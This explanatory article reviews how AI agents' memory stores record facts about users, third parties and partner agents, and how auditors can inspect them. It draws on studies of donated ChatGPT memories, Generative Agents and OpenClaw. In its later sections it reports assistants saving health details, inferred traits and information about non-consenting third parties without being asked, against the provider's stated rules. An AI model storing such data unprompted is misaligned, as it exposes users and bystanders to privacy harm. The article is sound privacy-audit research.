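# Auditing what AI agents' memory stores record about particular people and agents

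## What a memory store is and what an audit of it looks for

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions, such as searching files or booking appointments, as well as to produce text. Many agents keep information after a conversation ends. ChatGPT can store the fact that a user is vegetarian and use it in later chats, and groups of agents that solve problems together can keep scores showing which members tend to be right. An agent's memory store is everything it writes in one session and can read in a later one, including notes, files, database entries and tables of numbers.

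Some entries in these stores describe the agent's partners, the particular people or other agents it interacts with. An audit inspects the store to find out what it holds about them. This matters because, as *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out, a mistaken entry can keep shaping an agent's behaviour after the original exchange has dropped out of the model's input. The person described may not know the entry exists.

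### Why a language model forgets

A language model's learned knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use doesn't change. When a user sends a message, software gives the model the text of the conversation so far, and the model computes a large set of intermediate values from that text to produce a reply. Those values typically disappear when the request ends, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026). The model appears to remember what the user typed ten minutes ago only because its input still includes the earlier messages, which are absent when the user starts a new conversation.

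So memory across sessions is something that designers add. Some piece of software has to save text or numbers, and some piece of software has to put them back into the model's input. (Developers can also train information into the weights, and Huang and colleagues count that as memory too, but it leaves no separate entry that an auditor could open.)

### From a remark to a later answer

Dana, an invented user, has an assistant that schedules her meetings. While moving a call one Monday, she types that she would rather meet people in the morning. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) divides the memory operations that follow into writing, management and reading.

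Writing turns the remark into an entry, such as "Dana prefers morning meetings". Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this step in ChatGPT's exported logs for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They found that the model passes the text of a new memory to a tool called "bio", which returns the confirmation "model set context updated". They could then work backwards from each confirmation to the user message that triggered the entry. Users can ask for an entry, as in "remember that I like mornings", but ChatGPT also saves details unasked if they look useful for later.

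Management covers what happens to entries afterwards, such as merging duplicates or drawing general conclusions. In Zhang and colleagues' running example, an agent that recommends films to Alice concludes that she enjoys science fiction in the evening, then uses that conclusion as a default. A reflection is a general conclusion that an agent draws from earlier entries and saves as a new one. The term is familiar from Generative Agents, an early system that simulated people's daily lives. Dana's assistant might conclude from three declined invitations that she dislikes afternoons, even though she never told it so.

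Reading comes weeks later, when Dana asks for a slot with her accountant. A retrieval step selects the entries that seem to bear on the request, usually by measuring similarity, and puts them into the model's input beside her message. The model then suggests Tuesday at half past nine. Zhang and colleagues write the whole chain as one nested function, which in slightly simplified notation is:

next action = LLM{ R( P( M, W(a, o) ), c ) }

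Here a is the agent's last action and o is the response it got. W writes an entry from the two, P integrates that entry into the existing store M, and R retrieves what is relevant to the context c of the next action. W runs first, so P and R both work with any errors it makes, and Dana sees only the suggested time.

An entry can also exist without reaching the model. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) reproduces the log of an agent looking for background to a message from a transit coordinator called Darren. Its first three searches turned up nothing useful. When the agent opened one of its files directly, it found the project and meetings that the message concerned, but none of the files it read mentioned Darren. The search had missed a relevant file, and the store contained no note of who Darren was. An auditor who saw only the agent's final answer would struggle to tell these two failures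 apart.

### The forms a store can take

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, was a list of notes that the model wrote and saved during conversations. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, these notes tended to become outdated.

With searchable chat history, the old conversations themselves are the store. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how its assistant, Claude, can search a user's past chats on request. Nobody has extracted facts about Dana into separate entries, but nearly everything she ever typed can be searched.

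Many developers' systems use a vector database, which stores an embedding of each entry. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Given a new request, the database finds the entries whose embeddings are closest to the request's. Dana's assistant can therefore find "Early starts suit me" when it looks for a morning slot, although the entry shares no important word with the request. A human reader can't interpret the numbers, but an auditor can read the original text, which the system has to retrieve before the model can use the entry.

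Plain text files are much easier to inspect. The agent that looked for Darren had a main file called MEMORY.md and a folder of further notes, some of them dated. Claude's memory has also moved in this direction. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a list of short files, one per topic, that the user can edit. Other systems use tables, or graphs with points for people and things and lines for the relationships between them. In a graph, Dana's husband would probably have his own point.

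A generated profile is a summary that a background process writes from many conversations at once. OpenAI calls this process dreaming. It also rewrites old material, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This keeps the profile current but makes the history of any one sentence harder to trace.

Finally, some stores hold only numerical statistics about partners. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, had six agents answer questions and choose, in each round, whose answer to read before revising their own. For every pair, the store keeps how often the first agent consulted the second, the average reward that followed, and the figures that the selection algorithm needs. The reward is ½[(s after − s before) + s after], where s is the reader's score, so a partner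 gets credit when the reader improves or keeps an answer that was already good. The software saves these numbers and reloads them when the same agents meet again.

One product can combine several of these forms, and a single fact can end up in more than one. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) starts with the example of a scheduling assistant that retains a user's medical restriction. A later session can recover the restriction from a summary derived from the original entry, and the restriction may also shape a reusable skill. OpenAI similarly warns users in *Memory in ChatGPT* that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. An auditor who checks only one form of memory and finds nothing has therefore not shown that the fact is absent from the others.

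### Records about partners

A partner record is an entry that describes or rates one identifiable partner. "The office closes at six" is not a partner record, while "Dana prefers mornings" is. Suppose that after a few months the assistant's store contains four records about her:

- She prefers mornings. She said so.
- She is anxious before meetings. The assistant inferred this from messages she sent late the night before, asking whether anything had changed.
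- Her husband's name. She mentioned it when she asked to keep a Thursday evening free.
- She replies curtly when annoyed. The assistant inferred this from her two-word answers after it had double-booked her.

The record about mornings is a stated fact, while those about anxiety and curtness are inferred traits or feelings. An entry's wording does not settle which kind it is. Dash and colleagues print a real ChatGPT memory which records that a user has been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family. The user may have said this, or ChatGPT may have guessed it from their tone, and only the conversation would show which. If Dana had typed "I get anxious before meetings", the second record would also be a stated fact.

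The name of Dana's husband is information about a third party, someone whom one of the agent's partners mentions but who does not interact with the agent. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants whose operation extends beyond the one user they were built for, and they call people like him "non-users". The memory settings belong to the account holder, so a third party normally has no page on which to read or correct an entry. These records are intentional. Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers, and its announcement advertises that the assistant knows who the user's manager is and how she likes updates written.

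None of the four records rates Dana's reliability. Such ratings occur mainly where agents deal with other agents. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) distinguishes memory of "what happened" from memory of "who can be trusted, and when". For the latter, it keeps a matrix, a square grid of numbers that starts at zero, for each partner. After each question, the software shrinks the old values a little and adds new evidence tied to that type of question, positive if the partner was right and negative if it was wrong. The matrix can therefore record that a partner is trustworthy on mathematics but poor at looking things up. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses a simpler private trust score for each counterpart in repeated negotiations. The score starts at 0.5 and changes as the agent counts public events in the transcript. A reader can understand a score of 0.8 at a glance, but has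 to query a matrix with a particular question to get a rating.

### The auditor's four questions

An auditor wants to know what the store records, about whom, on what basis, and whether the agent's task needs it.

Finding out what a memory store records is mostly easy when it consists of text files, but it can be harder to tell whom an entry describes. Dash and colleagues cite an entry stating that a named person's occupation has changed to creative director for a fashion brand. The user had asked ChatGPT to make the occupation "more interesting", so the person was presumably a character in something the user was writing. Family members may also share an account, in which case "the user" refers to several people.

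Dash and colleagues rate the basis of an entry on a five-point scale from "directly stated" to "unsupported or contradicted". When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". The scoring model rated this as weakly supported, since people can ask for such a list on behalf of a friend. Checking the basis requires reading the conversation as well as the entry, and often more of the conversation than the cited passage. *Memory Is a Derivation* tested entries against the passages that the system had cited as their source. Where those passages were insufficient, a wider search of the earlier history found support for about 60% of the entries. Roughly a fifth of all entries remained unsupported even after that search, but an auditor who reads only the cited passages will report too many errors. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that if the system never recorded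 where entries came from, an audit can inspect only their current value.

The question of need is the only one an auditor cannot answer by reading. An excess record is a partner record that the task does not need by the auditor's stated standard, and reasonable standards conflict. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, includes one instruction to use a memory only when it is "strictly necessary to answer correctly" and another with the rule that "a personalized response is always better than a generic one". These instructions cover how memories are used, but the same conflict arises over which memories to keep. Under the second, more permissive rule, almost any record about Dana has a purpose.

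### Three levels of access

How well an auditor can answer these questions depends on how much of the store they can read. Sometimes they can read all of it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) replayed conversation histories to two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and then audited what they had stored. The audit covered Hermes's user records, general memories and skill files, and every fact OpenJarvis had extracted. An auditor who has both the whole store and the conversation history can check what an entry asserts and where it came from.

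Commercial products usually give outsiders access only to the visible memory, the part shown to users. Anthropic tells users that everything Claude remembers is listed under Topics in the settings. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers and may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. An outsider cannot confirm either statement by looking at the visible memory. A legal request for one's own data can help. Dash and colleagues obtained memory entries, together with the messages they came from, through such requests.

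An auditor with the narrowest access sees only the assistant's answers. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) combine answers with the visible memory to audit five commercial assistants. They look at the memory page where there is one, ask a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and then ask about one attribute at a time. They count an attribute as stored if it appears in any of these steps. Answers are weaker evidence than entries because a model may guess correctly or deny having something that is there. It may also draw on old chats rather than a saved entry, so Jarin and colleagues deleted the chat history before measuring what persistent memory held. Even a truthful answer such as "yes, you're anxious before meetings" would not show Dana why the assistant believes it.

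### Does the assistant need what it has on Dana?

Even the record of her preference for mornings may not meet the "strictly necessary" rule. The preference is relevant because the assistant's whole job is choosing times, but the assistant could instead offer two slots and let her pick. Most people would probably find the rule too severe for a scheduling assistant.

The record about Dana's anxiety could be useful, because the assistant could leave a gap before each meeting or send the agenda early. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports interviews in which seven participants welcomed an assistant that carried disability or bodily information forward, because it spared them from explaining themselves again. It also reports that some assistants applied a stored fact indiscriminately, and Dana may not want her anxiety to come up when she books a holiday. An entry that says "keep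 fifteen minutes free before meetings" would provide most of the benefit without making a claim about her state of mind. It is arguable whether the original entry counts as health information, which Anthropic excludes from Claude's memory by default.

Her husband's name is useful if the assistant has to send him an invitation or recognise that dinner with him is a private appointment. Recording "family" would be enough to keep Thursday evening free, and he never agreed to be in the store.

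The last record, about Dana's curt replies, is presumably the one she would least like to find on a settings page. It might help with scheduling, though it seems unrelated. An assistant that treats a two-word answer as a sign of its own mistake might check the calendar again and catch a double booking. But it might equally conclude that Dana is angry when she is only busy. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) gives its annotators three lists: facts that suit a task, facts that don't, and facts whose appropriateness is "genuinely disputed". At least three of Dana's four records probably belong on the third list.

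## What memory systems are designed to record about partners

An auditor can learn much about a memory store before opening it by reading the code, prompts and published policies that govern what goes in. These also provide a first standard for judging whether the store records too much. An entry about a partner's feelings is at least intentional if the designers told the agent to record them. If the designers told it to leave out health information, an auditor can see that an entry about a diagnosis breaks their rule without having to decide what a scheduling assistant needs to record.

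### The memory stream in Generative Agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a simulated village of 25 characters whose words and actions came from the language model gpt-3.5-turbo. Every character starts with a one-paragraph biography, which the software splits at its semicolons and saves as separate memories. John Lin, who keeps the pharmacy, starts with the memory that his neighbour Sam Moore is "a kind and nice man". The researchers wrote this partner record, and John's agent has it before the two first talk in the simulation.

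From then on, everything an agent perceives goes into its memory stream, a list of entries that each have a description in ordinary English, a creation time and a last access time. The game server reports all the characters and objects within a set visual range. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the cafe, might record "Maria Lopez is studying for a Chemistry test while drinking coffee" and then "The refrigerator is empty". The system stores the entry about Maria without checking whether it is relevant to Isabella.

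The selection comes at retrieval, when the software scores every entry against the situation at hand:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

An entry's recency score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved it. The score falls to about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Each retrieval resets it to 1, so entries the agent retrieves often keep a high score.

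The language model rates an entry's importance from 1 to 10 once, when the software creates the entry. In the prompt, 1 is purely mundane, like brushing teeth, and 10 is extremely poignant, like a break-up or a college acceptance. The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8. The rating probably favours entries about other people, because one of the two examples of a 10 is a break-up.

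Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the current query, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The software then rescales each of the three quantities so that the lowest value among the entries becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights, the αs, to 1. The model receives the top-scoring entries that fit into its input.

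Suppose the query concerns the relationship between two students, Klaus Mueller and Maria Lopez, and Klaus's store holds only three entries. The raw figures here are invented:

| Entry | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled recency + importance + relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus talks with Maria about their research | 10 | 5 | 0.85 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2.00 |
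| Klaus reads a book on gentrification | 3 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.77 + 0.5 + 0.2 | 1.47 |
| The library desk is unoccupied | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |

The conversation with Maria ranks first although it is the oldest entry. The raw recency values run only from 0.951 to 0.995, but rescaling gives that gap as much weight as the whole difference in importance between entries. An entry's rank therefore depends on the other entries in the store, so an auditor who wants to know which partner records will reach the model has to score them all.

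According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme, so they may well be ranking entries about real users with a formula that Park and colleagues devised for fictional villagers.

### From seeing Maria to a conclusion about her

Park and colleagues use an agent named Klaus to explain why observations alone were not enough. When a user asks Klaus which of the people he knows he would choose to spend an hour with, and he has only observations in memory, he picks Wolfgang, a neighbour in his dormitory. He has interacted with Wolfgang most often, although the two only ever see each other in passing.

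Reflection is supposed to fix this. It works as follows:

1. The software adds up the importance ratings of the latest events. When the sum exceeds 150, it starts a reflection. In practice this happened two or three times per game day.
2. The model receives the 100 most recent entries and has to name the "3 most salient high-level questions" that they can answer about their subjects. One example is "What is the relationship between Klaus Mueller and Maria Lopez?"
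3. The software uses each question as a retrieval query and gathers the relevant entries, including earlier reflections.
4. The model receives these entries as numbered statements. It has to infer five insights and cite the numbers of the statements behind each one.
5. The software saves each insight in the memory stream as a new entry, with pointers to the entries that the model cited.

In Park and colleagues' example, the model outputs the conclusion that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification and cites statements 1, 2, 8 and 15.

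The questions in the second step can be about people other than Klaus. The "subjects" are whoever appears in the last 100 entries, and Maria can appear simply because she was within view. The agent can conclude from entries about her work that she puts effort into her own research, in a different field. It concludes from the hours Klaus spends on his project that he is passionate about research. It combines these into a further reflection that the two share an interest, and Klaus now chooses Maria.

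So an event that Maria's character may not even have noticed as an interaction becomes a lasting judgement of what she is like. Sheverev and colleagues describe the memory stream as an append-only log, which means that new entries never replace old ones. If Maria gave up her research, Klaus's agent would record whatever it saw of that, but the earlier conclusion would stay in the stream and could be retrieved instead of the new entries. This would probably happen often, since a general statement about Maria is relevant to more questions than a note that she was in the library on Tuesday.

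The pointers are very useful to an auditor, who can follow them from any conclusion down to the observations, but they don't guarantee that the conclusion follows. Park and colleagues give "Klaus Mueller is reading a book on gentrification" as an example of a recent record. One of the numbered statements is that Klaus *enjoys* reading a book on gentrification, which they explain is an earlier reflection. If it came from the observation about reading, the model added the enjoyment itself and then used it as evidence for the next reflection. The same could happen with a claim about Maria.

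Agents also summarise what they know about a partner during an encounter. When John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the software retrieves memories with the query "What is [observer]'s relationship with the [observed entity]?" and a second query about what Eddy is doing. The model summarises the results: Eddy is John's son, is working on a composition for his class, and likes to walk when he thinks about music. John then asks Eddy how the composition is going. Park and colleagues describe this summary as part of the prompt for John's reaction, not as a new entry in the stream. An auditor who reads only the stream would find the memories behind the summary but might not find the summary itself, which shaped what John said.

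### A relationship and a feeling after each conversation

In the original generative agents system, each conversation requires 30 to 45 retrieved events, or about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). With so many events in the prompt, agents could still lose track of who somebody was. *Affordable Generative Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Klaus, who enjoys discussing his studies, occasionally mistook Isabella for a fellow student. The paper's own version of the system, built mainly to save money, gives every partner an explicit record. It replaces the retrieved events with a summary of about 100 tokens and two labels, for example "Relationship: acquaintances, Feeling: friendly".

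This part of the store is called Social Memory. All relationships start as "Unknown". During a conversation, the software retrieves events relevant to what the partner has just said, picks out the new ones and condenses them into the summary for that partner. When the conversation ends, the model receives the current relationship and feeling labels with a summary of the dialogue, and updates the labels. In a run with three characters, Klaus and Maria became colleagues after discussing their research at the cafe, and Isabella became an acquaintance after chatting with them while serving.

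Yu and colleagues tracked relationships across a whole town by collecting the relationship terms from runs with 25 characters and having GPT-4 rate how close a relationship each term described. A score of 0 meant strangers, 3 acquaintances, 5 co-workers and 10 a married couple. Tom Moreno and Yuriko Yamamoto began as strangers and reached 5. Averaged over several runs, relationships in the town moved towards the level of acquaintances.

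These labels are easier to audit than a memory stream in one respect, since anyone can see at a glance how Klaus's agent classifies Maria. It is harder to work out why, because the label "Feeling: friendly" doesn't identify the conversation that produced it, whereas a reflection in the original system includes pointers to the memories behind it.

These records don't seem excessive, because the agents' task is to simulate social life, and a character has to tell a friend from a stranger to do that. The confusion over Isabella suggests that the relationship label is useful. A field reading "Feeling: irritated" in the store of Dana's scheduling assistant would need some other justification, even if the same code updated it.

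Still, an agent can retrieve too much about its partners even when they are the focus. In the three-character town, Social Memory alone cut total token use to 58.6% of the original system's. When GPT-4 rated how human the dialogue seemed on a five-point scale, the full token-saving system scored 4.01 and the original scored 3.97. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but the result suggests that much of what the original system retrieved for a conversation added little to the dialogue.

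### The workspace files of an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is open-source software for running a personal agent on one's own machine. It keeps the agent's memory as Markdown, a simple text format, in a folder called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and OpenClaw's *Memory overview* assign the contents as follows:

| File | Intended contents |
|---|---|
| USER.md | The owner's stable preferences, communication style, relationships and current projects |
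| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions that don't belong in a profile |
| memory/YYYY-MM-DD.md | Daily notes: detailed observations, session summaries, running context |
| DREAMS.md | Reports on background consolidation, for a human to review |
| SOUL.md | The agent's own persona, tone and boundaries |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name, "vibe" and emoji |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory |

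In OpenClaw, the owner has a dedicated file, USER.md, but third parties don't. Under OpenClaw's *User model*, a relationship goes in USER.md if it "changes how the user should be assisted". Dana's husband would presumably qualify. A detailed observation about him would go into a daily note, and a lasting fact could end up in MEMORY.md. On installations with several signed-in people, each can have a personal USER.md, but someone who only comes up in conversation still has no file. An auditor therefore has to search all the free text to find everything about one third party.

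OpenClaw gives unusually specific advice on how to word entries in the owner's profile. Entries should be directives beginning with a word such as "Always", "Never" or "Prefer", as in "Prefer concise progress updates during implementation work." The agent should "store only details that improve assistance" and not turn the file into "a dossier". The format favours an entry about leaving a gap before Dana's meetings over one about her anxiety, but it doesn't prevent the agent from recording the anxiety, because "Always be gentle with Dana, who is anxious" is also a directive.

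An earlier *USER template* for the same file had the heading "About Your Human". Besides a name, pronouns and time zone, it called for notes on what the person cares about, what annoys them and what makes them laugh, with the advice to "build this over time". Like the current template, it included a warning against building a dossier, but an entry about Dana's curt replies would have fitted it much better. OpenClaw also once told agents to write "thoughts, decisions, opinions, lessons learned" in MEMORY.md. The current *AGENTS.md template* limits that file to significant events, decisions, lessons and lasting facts outside the profile.

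OpenClaw's setup command adds missing files without overwriting existing ones, so a workspace created last spring may not have these changes. The auditor should read the copy of AGENTS.md in that workspace as well as the one on the website.

The current documentation is also inconsistent about dates. *User model* and OpenClaw's *USER template* require a line above each directive with the date of the observation and a status, either "active" or "superseded". *Agent workspace*, *Memory overview* and the AGENTS.md template tell the agent to leave this information out, replace outdated directives and keep any useful history in the daily notes. If the agent follows the first rule, an auditor can see in USER.md that Dana used to prefer long explanations and when the agent noticed. Under the second rule, the auditor has to look for that evidence in a daily note, which the agent may not have written.

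Text gets into these files by several routes. While working, the agent follows the instruction in AGENTS.md to "capture decisions, context, and things to remember" and to skip secrets unless someone asks it to keep them. Before OpenClaw summarizes a long conversation, it runs an extra turn, invisible to the user, that reminds the agent to save important context, which the agent can add to the daily note. A background process, which OpenClaw, like OpenAI, calls dreaming, later moves some material from the notes to MEMORY.md. To be moved, a passage must pass thresholds for its overall score, how often the agent has recalled it, and how varied the queries that recalled it were. A colleague whom Dana asks about every day in different contexts is therefore more likely to get a permanent entry than one she mentioned once.

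OpenClaw also keeps session transcripts in a separate database outside the workspace, and a user can make them searchable. An auditor who copies only the Markdown files will miss the transcripts.

### OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT

OpenAI doesn't publish anything as detailed as the OpenClaw files, but it has commented on what ChatGPT should leave out. When it announced the memory feature in February 2024, it told Axios that it had taken steps to steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025).

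The clearest current rule against remembering sensitive information is in OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the help page for a year-end review feature. OpenAI writes there that ChatGPT "is trained not to proactively remember sensitive information, such as health details", unless users explicitly ask it to. The main help article on memory does not include this rule. In that article, OpenAI says only that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it" and recommends a temporary chat without personalisation to anyone who wants to avoid this.

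The pages also differ on whether ChatGPT saves details without being asked. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines saved memories as details the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The main article also includes details that ChatGPT saves by itself as "useful context", where that behaviour is available. The broader definition is safer for an auditor, because Dash and colleagues found unrequested memories in ChatGPT's logs, and the rule about health details would have no purpose if ChatGPT saved only what users asked for.

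Even the strict version leaves gaps. It restricts only what ChatGPT remembers "proactively", and OpenAI gives health details as an example of sensitive information without listing the other kinds. ChatGPT can also refer to past chats, so it could still draw on a diagnosis that was never saved as a memory. Neither the main article nor the year-end page has a rule about people the user mentions. Neither page requires ChatGPT to omit the name of Dana's husband, or his illness if she asked for advice about it, unless the model also counted his illness as sensitive.

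The company also promotes uses that depend on health information. Axios reports that Wadsworth Kaplan of OpenAI had ChatGPT recommend vaccinations for a trip based on its memory of her health history. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT proposed a fifth because of lab results Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded, and the nurse agreed. This complies with the rule if she had asked ChatGPT to keep the information or if it came from her old chats. But it shows why a blanket ban would be unpopular with some users, and why an auditor must find out how a health entry got there before treating it as a violation.

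Some ChatGPT memories do appear to break OpenAI's policy. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella sorts part of a collection of real memories into categories that the policy excludes.

### Where the model decides

A design is most informative about what a memory store will contain when software writes the entries or the format is narrow. Smallville's code puts nearby characters into the memory stream, and a store of only consultation counts and average rewards cannot hold a remark about somebody's husband. Free text can include anything. OpenClaw's 4,000-character budget for USER.md limits how much of the file the model receives, not how much the agent can write, and no comparable mechanism enforces the instruction not to build a dossier. OpenAI's phrase "trained not to" likewise describes a tendency of the model, not a filter that blocks certain entries.

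Suppose Dana tells her assistant that a new medication makes her drowsy after lunch. An agent under OpenClaw's rules could write "Prefer morning meetings", which is all it needs for the calendar. It could also record the medication in the daily note in case the dose changes, which would be defensible under the instruction to save "things to remember". A different model, or the same model on another day, might put the drug's name in her profile. The instructions would be the same in all three cases, so an auditor who had read only those could not tell which of these entries Dana's store contains.

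## What donated ChatGPT memories contain

OpenAI's published rules leave much of what ChatGPT saves about real people up to the model, so finding out what it saves requires reading real entries. OpenAI doesn't share these entries with outsiders, so researchers have used data donation, in which users request a copy of their own records from the company and give it to them.

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used this right to collect the ChatGPT histories of 300 people from Europe and the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers paid each participant $5 to request their data from OpenAI and upload it to the researchers'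 website, plus $2 for a survey. They did not collect the file containing the account holder's name, phone number and email address, although the conversations themselves could still identify a person.

Dash and colleagues searched 80 of these histories and found 2,050 memory entries from 65 people; the other 15 had none. The "bio" tool's confirmations let the researchers trace each entry to the message that triggered it.

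Garimella analysed a larger collection of 12,112 entries from 766 of the more than 1,200 people who had donated. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write in *How People Use ChatGPT* that they recruited these donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, another site for paid online tasks. The donors used ChatGPT's export feature, and a script removed personal information such as their names and email addresses before the upload.

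### Who donates

These donors are not typical ChatGPT users. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Dash and colleagues studied the memories of 80 donors, of whom 58 were men and 53 were under 35.

Many people also drop out before donating. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 767 of 2,884 participants, or 27%, completed a study that asked for their ChatGPT history. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 80% of people were willing to donate data but only a third of those managed to, or about 27% overall. People who trusted the researchers were more likely to donate.

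It isn't clear whether donated histories understate or overstate how much sensitive material ChatGPT saves. Someone who has told ChatGPT about an addiction might well decide not to donate, but people that guarded may also tell ChatGPT less. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends adding a questionnaire to learn about the people who refuse. Karnam and colleagues gave their survey after the donation, so it covers only people who donated.

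### Did users ask for these entries?

To find out who initiated each entry, Dash and colleagues searched the triggering messages for expressions such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". They found a request behind 84 of the 2,050 entries, or 4%. The widely quoted 96% is the share for which the search found no request.

That search could miss requests such as "From now on, answer in French", which contains none of the expressions the paper lists. Those expressions are all in English, but 30 of the 65 people with entries wrote mainly in other languages. The search could also wrongly count messages like "I can't remember the name of that film" because they contain a trigger word.

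Garimella reports that only 0.6% of his 12,112 entries, or about 73, show any sign that the user requested them. He used the language model GPT-5 to label the entries, and his post doesn't mention searching the messages that triggered them. If GPT-5 saw only the entries, it probably missed most requests. When Dana types "remember that I like mornings", ChatGPT may save "Dana prefers mornings", and it might save the same entry without being asked.

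*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) helps to explain the gap. Zaman and Hoque apparently worked with the same donors as Garimella, since they also report 766 people with memories, but they searched the users' messages, as Dash and colleagues did.

| Study | How it detected a request | What it counted | Share requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Trigger words in the user's message | 2,050 entries | 4% |
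| Zaman and Hoque | Trigger words in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for typos | 7,051 logs, one per conversation | 4.6% |
| Garimella | Labels from GPT-5 | 12,112 entries | 0.6% |

Zaman and Hoque's 4.6% amounts to about 327 conversations. Even if each contained only one requested entry, that would be 2.7% of Garimella's 12,112 entries, more than four times his figure of 0.6%. Counting by conversation therefore explains only part of the difference, and differences in how the studies detect requests probably explain most of the rest. The 4% and 0.6% figures don't show that Europeans and Americans ask ChatGPT to remember things seven times as often as people elsewhere.

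All three studies still find no visible user request for at least 95% of what they counted. ChatGPT may have told users about these entries, since OpenAI says it notifies them when it saves or updates a memory. But the notification did not always appear when Zaman and Hoque tested this.

### Names, jobs, illnesses and passwords

Dash and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o sort the entries by the GDPR's categories. It found personal data in 28% of the 2,050 entries and specially protected data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, in 7%. Of the 65 people with entries, 91% had at least one entry with personal data and 54% had at least one with specially protected data.

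A lawyer would probably arrive at a figure higher than 28%. The GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, which would cover nearly everything in a named user's memory. But the instructions to GPT-4o gave a language preference as an example of *non*-personal information. The figure therefore mainly counts details that could help identify someone, and might leave out a memory such as "Dana prefers mornings". Even under this narrower definition, the figure is approximate, because GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

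Names are among the most common details. The paper reports them in "41% of entries", which must mean entries with personal data, or about 11% of all entries. Garimella found names in 14.6% of his 12,112 entries, despite the attempt to remove them. He found locations in 4.2%, including 29 entries with a postcode or address, family details in 3.7%, and economic data such as an occupation or employer in 5.8%.

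Health information appears in 61% of the specially protected entries in Dash and colleagues' sample. OpenAI says ChatGPT should not save such details proactively. The paper doesn't report how many of these health entries users had requested. However, about 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) are specially protected, and the search found only 84 requests of any kind, so at least 60 or so protected entries had no detected request. It is less clear whether all of those break OpenAI's rule, because its public wording gives only health as an example. Dash and colleagues take a longer list, which includes race and religion, from a leaked copy of ChatGPT's instructions.

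About 65% of the entries in Garimella's collection were mundane, recording nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. One, for example, records that the user is learning intermediate Mandarin. He classed 84 entries (0.7%) as highly sensitive. These came from 46 of the 766 users (6%) and covered subjects such as addiction, domestic violence and immigration status.

He also looked for types of information that OpenAI had said ChatGPT should not intentionally keep. GPT-5 classified six entries as passwords. Most only described how a login system worked, but one contained the username and password for a student's database homework, and another contained a working access token for an analytics account. Of the 23 entries labelled as medical records, every one that Garimella checked was a specific clinical disclosure, such as a list of six psychiatric drugs with doses.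 The single entry labelled as financial accounts contained sensitive information about missed mortgage payments and the threat of foreclosure, but no account number.

Percentages like these depend heavily on what the category includes. Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 41% of their 7,051 logs, but 62% of those disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation, and another 17% were habits such as diet and exercise. Their labelling model gave 82% of all the logs its lowest risk score, which the instructions reserve for text with no personal health data or for purely general questions. By that score, at most 18% of the logs should contain a health disclosure, so the model seems to have applied its categories inconsistently.

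### People the user mentions

In Garimella's collection, 703 entries (5.8%) contained identifying information about real people other than the user, which he writes was more than he expected. These entries came from 205 of the 766 users (27%). They recorded children's names and ages, spouses' employers, ex-partners' behaviour and what colleagues thought of the user.

Some third-party records are useful. An assistant that helps with a child's homework needs to know roughly how old the child is, though probably not the child's name. ChatGPT seems to have less reason to keep an account of how a user's ex-partner behaved, unless the user often comes back for advice about it. The figures show how common third-party records are, but don't separate the useful ones from the excessive ones.

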